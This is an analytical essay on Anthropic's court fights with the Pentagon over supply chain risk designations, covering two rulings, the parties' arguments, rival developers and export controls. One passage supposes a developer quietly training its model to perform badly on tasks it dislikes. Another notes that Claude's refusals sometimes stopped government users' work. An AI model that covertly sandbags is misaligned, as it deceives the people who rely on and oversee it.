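Lin ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law. On free speech, she had to decide whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and whether the government would have acted the same way without them.

Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in the government's own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its behaviour in the press as a reason to distrust it. The Pentagon replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. She rejected this argument because the two restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised the company and cleared it for secret work. No one had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

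The two years of good relations are weaker evidence than Lin suggests, because the Pentagon changed its requirements for every AI supplier in January, and a buyer may reasonably lose confidence in a supplier that rejects a new requirement. The posts are stronger evidence, because an official concerned only with sabotage would have had no reason to tell military suppliers to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

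On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and ended its right to compete for federal work without first hearing its side. A hearing could have made a difference, because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model running on the Pentagon's systems. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement model, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. In court, the government's lawyers stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. They relied instead on the risk of Anthropic hiding changes in a future model.

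Lin also held that the Pentagon had broken section 3252, because Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk and the law gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. The law allows exclusion only if milder measures are not reasonably available, but nothing in the Pentagon's records showed which ones it had considered. Lin ruled against Anthropic on a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She set aside the designation and made the injunction permanent, according to Techdirt.

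### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas began with the text of section 4713, which applies if anyone could "manipulate" a product so that it withholds some of its functions. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas noted that these refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting work done. He therefore concluded that the law applied.

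Anthropic's good intentions did not matter to Katsas, who wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic's inability to reach a model after delivery did not help its case either, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old models that are "trapped in amber".

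Katsas also accepted that milder measures were not reasonably available. The Pentagon could have examined each use of Claude by each major contractor, but he thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of those reviews.

The Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. Katsas found that any error was harmless because earlier notice would not have changed the result. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's reply and confirmed its decision on 3 June. This is one of his weaker points, because Hegseth had announced on 27 February that his decision was final, and an official who has publicly committed himself may be harder to persuade than one who has yet to decide.

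On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its restrictions, so she did not think the law applied to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of them. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking a designation.

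Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon can simply buy from someone else when a supplier openly refuses its terms. Katsas adopted a much broader reading than the dispute required. Leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. By his reasoning, an agency could treat any of these developers as a supply chain risk if it also found exclusion necessary. The government had already conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The defense secretary would then largely decide which developer to exclude.

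In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different government actions under different definitions, so an agency can lose in one and still win in the other. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which concerns adversaries, since they did not control how his court read the broader law, which covers any person.

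As a result, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts and their subcontracts. The president's ban on use by other agencies and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business remain blocked. A defence contractor can use Claude for its commercial customers, but not for Pentagon work.

The courts are harder to reconcile on motive. Both read Michael's memo. Lin found that it showed retaliation for Anthropic's statements, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its terms. They differ partly because Lin was also reviewing the two angry posts. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, so it seems unlikely that he was retaliating in only one of them.

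On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do.

The D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case when Samuel Morse reviewed its record on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

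In California the government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against the August judgment.

### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how the country fights, within limits that Congress sets. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses takes over part of that decision, though nobody elected it. Commanders may also have no time to ask what a contract means. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to a restriction. A commander would not want to depend on such a call, even if the company always agreed.

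Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit. His response to Lin's judgment, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty matters because an army that has built its planning around Claude cannot replace it quickly.

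This is a good reason to insist on the clause and to buy from someone else if a supplier refuses it. The Pentagon could also reasonably tell contractors not to build Claude into weapons systems, since Anthropic's restrictions would then affect the Pentagon through its contractors. However, the argument does not justify banning a contractor from using Claude to write advertisements for commercial products. Thayer's distinction between declining business and keeping control also fits Anthropic awkwardly, because the company had offered to leave.

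### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's supporters, who filed 15 briefs in the D.C. Circuit, argued that punishing one supplier for refusing would deter others from working with the government at all. They included former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups and Alan Rozenshtein, who wrote the fullest analysis of how the DPA applies to AI.

The technology industry's trade associations gave Lin the most direct evidence. They said the ban had led to terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and confusion over products that already contained work done with Claude. Their members feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing. The D.C. Circuit's ruling increased this uncertainty, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The association represents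 companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers.

A penalty for refusing may also make suppliers less honest about their doubts. Anthropic stated its two restrictions openly, but a developer that saw what happened might sign an "all lawful uses" clause and quietly train its model to perform badly on tasks it disliked. This would be much closer than open refusal to the sabotage Congress had in mind, and harder for the Pentagon to detect. No one has shown that any developer has done this.

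The evidence so far does not show that suppliers are staying away. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The trade associations describe what their members fear, and companies that decide not to enter the defence market seldom say so in public. If suppliers are deterred, the effect will probably take years to appear.

### How rival developers responded

OpenAI's agreement supports Hegseth's claim that he had other suppliers. According to Techdirt, Sam Altman told employees that they might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, but said, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Still, OpenAI had said that its agreement included a safety layer, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

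The ban probably did not cause OpenAI to sign, since the two sides could hardly have negotiated an agreement from scratch in a few hours. But the ban changed OpenAI's position afterwards. If OpenAI later wanted a restriction of its own, it would know what had happened to Anthropic, so although it had joined willingly, it would be staying under threat.

Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers' approach and filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic. Another developer can take over a contract within hours, but it may have trouble if the researchers it needs dislike the terms.

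### What the Pentagon gained and lost

The Pentagon avoided accepting a restriction it considered wrong in principle, and won a ruling that lets it exclude other suppliers on similar grounds. But it had asked for Claude without the two limits and did not get it. It also lost a model Hegseth had praised three days before banning it.

The government soon wanted Anthropic's help again. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in software. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited in Lin's judgment, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using the model. If the reports are right, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's best model even though the rest of the department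 had excluded the company.

Lin thought these talks were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government could answer that it may accept risks from a uniquely useful tool that it wouldn't accept from an ordinary chatbot. Either way, Anthropic's bargaining power came from being ahead of its competitors, and a developer with an average model might have waited much longer for an invitation to the White House.

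In June the government put export controls on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both, according to Techdirt. The government acted because Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and there is no clear evidence that the contract dispute played any part. The export controls were a more powerful tool than the supply chain designation, which affected one department's purchases, because they led Anthropic to withdraw its newest products from all its customers.

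Anthropic had warned that the ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers asked what the government's actions meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and by December investors valued the company at more than a trillion dollars. The government cited this growth to argue that the ban had done little harm. Lin gave the argument little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the ban from late March, which leaves the effect of the full ban unknown.

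Even the narrower exclusion may lead contractors to drop Anthropic's products where the law doesn't require it. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate the products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that works for the Pentagon and for banks may find it simpler to use one model for both.

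### Exclusion is not compulsion

The lawsuits do not appear to have delayed any military programme. Lin's injunction let the Pentagon change suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit never suspended the Pentagon's exclusion order. Replacing Claude was slow because of the work involved, for which the Pentagon's chief information officer had allowed up to 180 days. In April the administration was complying with the injunction and letting government staff and contractors continue to use Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The injunction therefore postponed a ban that would have interrupted the government's work.

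If Anthropic had instead sued over a DPA order, an injunction would have kept the Pentagon waiting for something that only Anthropic could provide. Hegseth avoided that risk by excluding Anthropic, but gave up any chance of obtaining the product. The dispute is therefore good evidence of how a developer responds to a threat, but not of how well that developer would work under orders.

Exclusion also only puts pressure on a supplier that needs the customer. The Pentagon's whole agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A specialist defence contractor could not have refused so easily. Hegseth's order to all military suppliers was much more threatening because it could have reached Anthropic's cloud providers and largest customers. That order was the part Lin blocked.

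The government came closest to compulsion in the terms of the phase-out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, even though he called it a security risk. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Anthropic had already offered to help with the move to another supplier, so the government never had to identify a legal basis for carrying out the threat.
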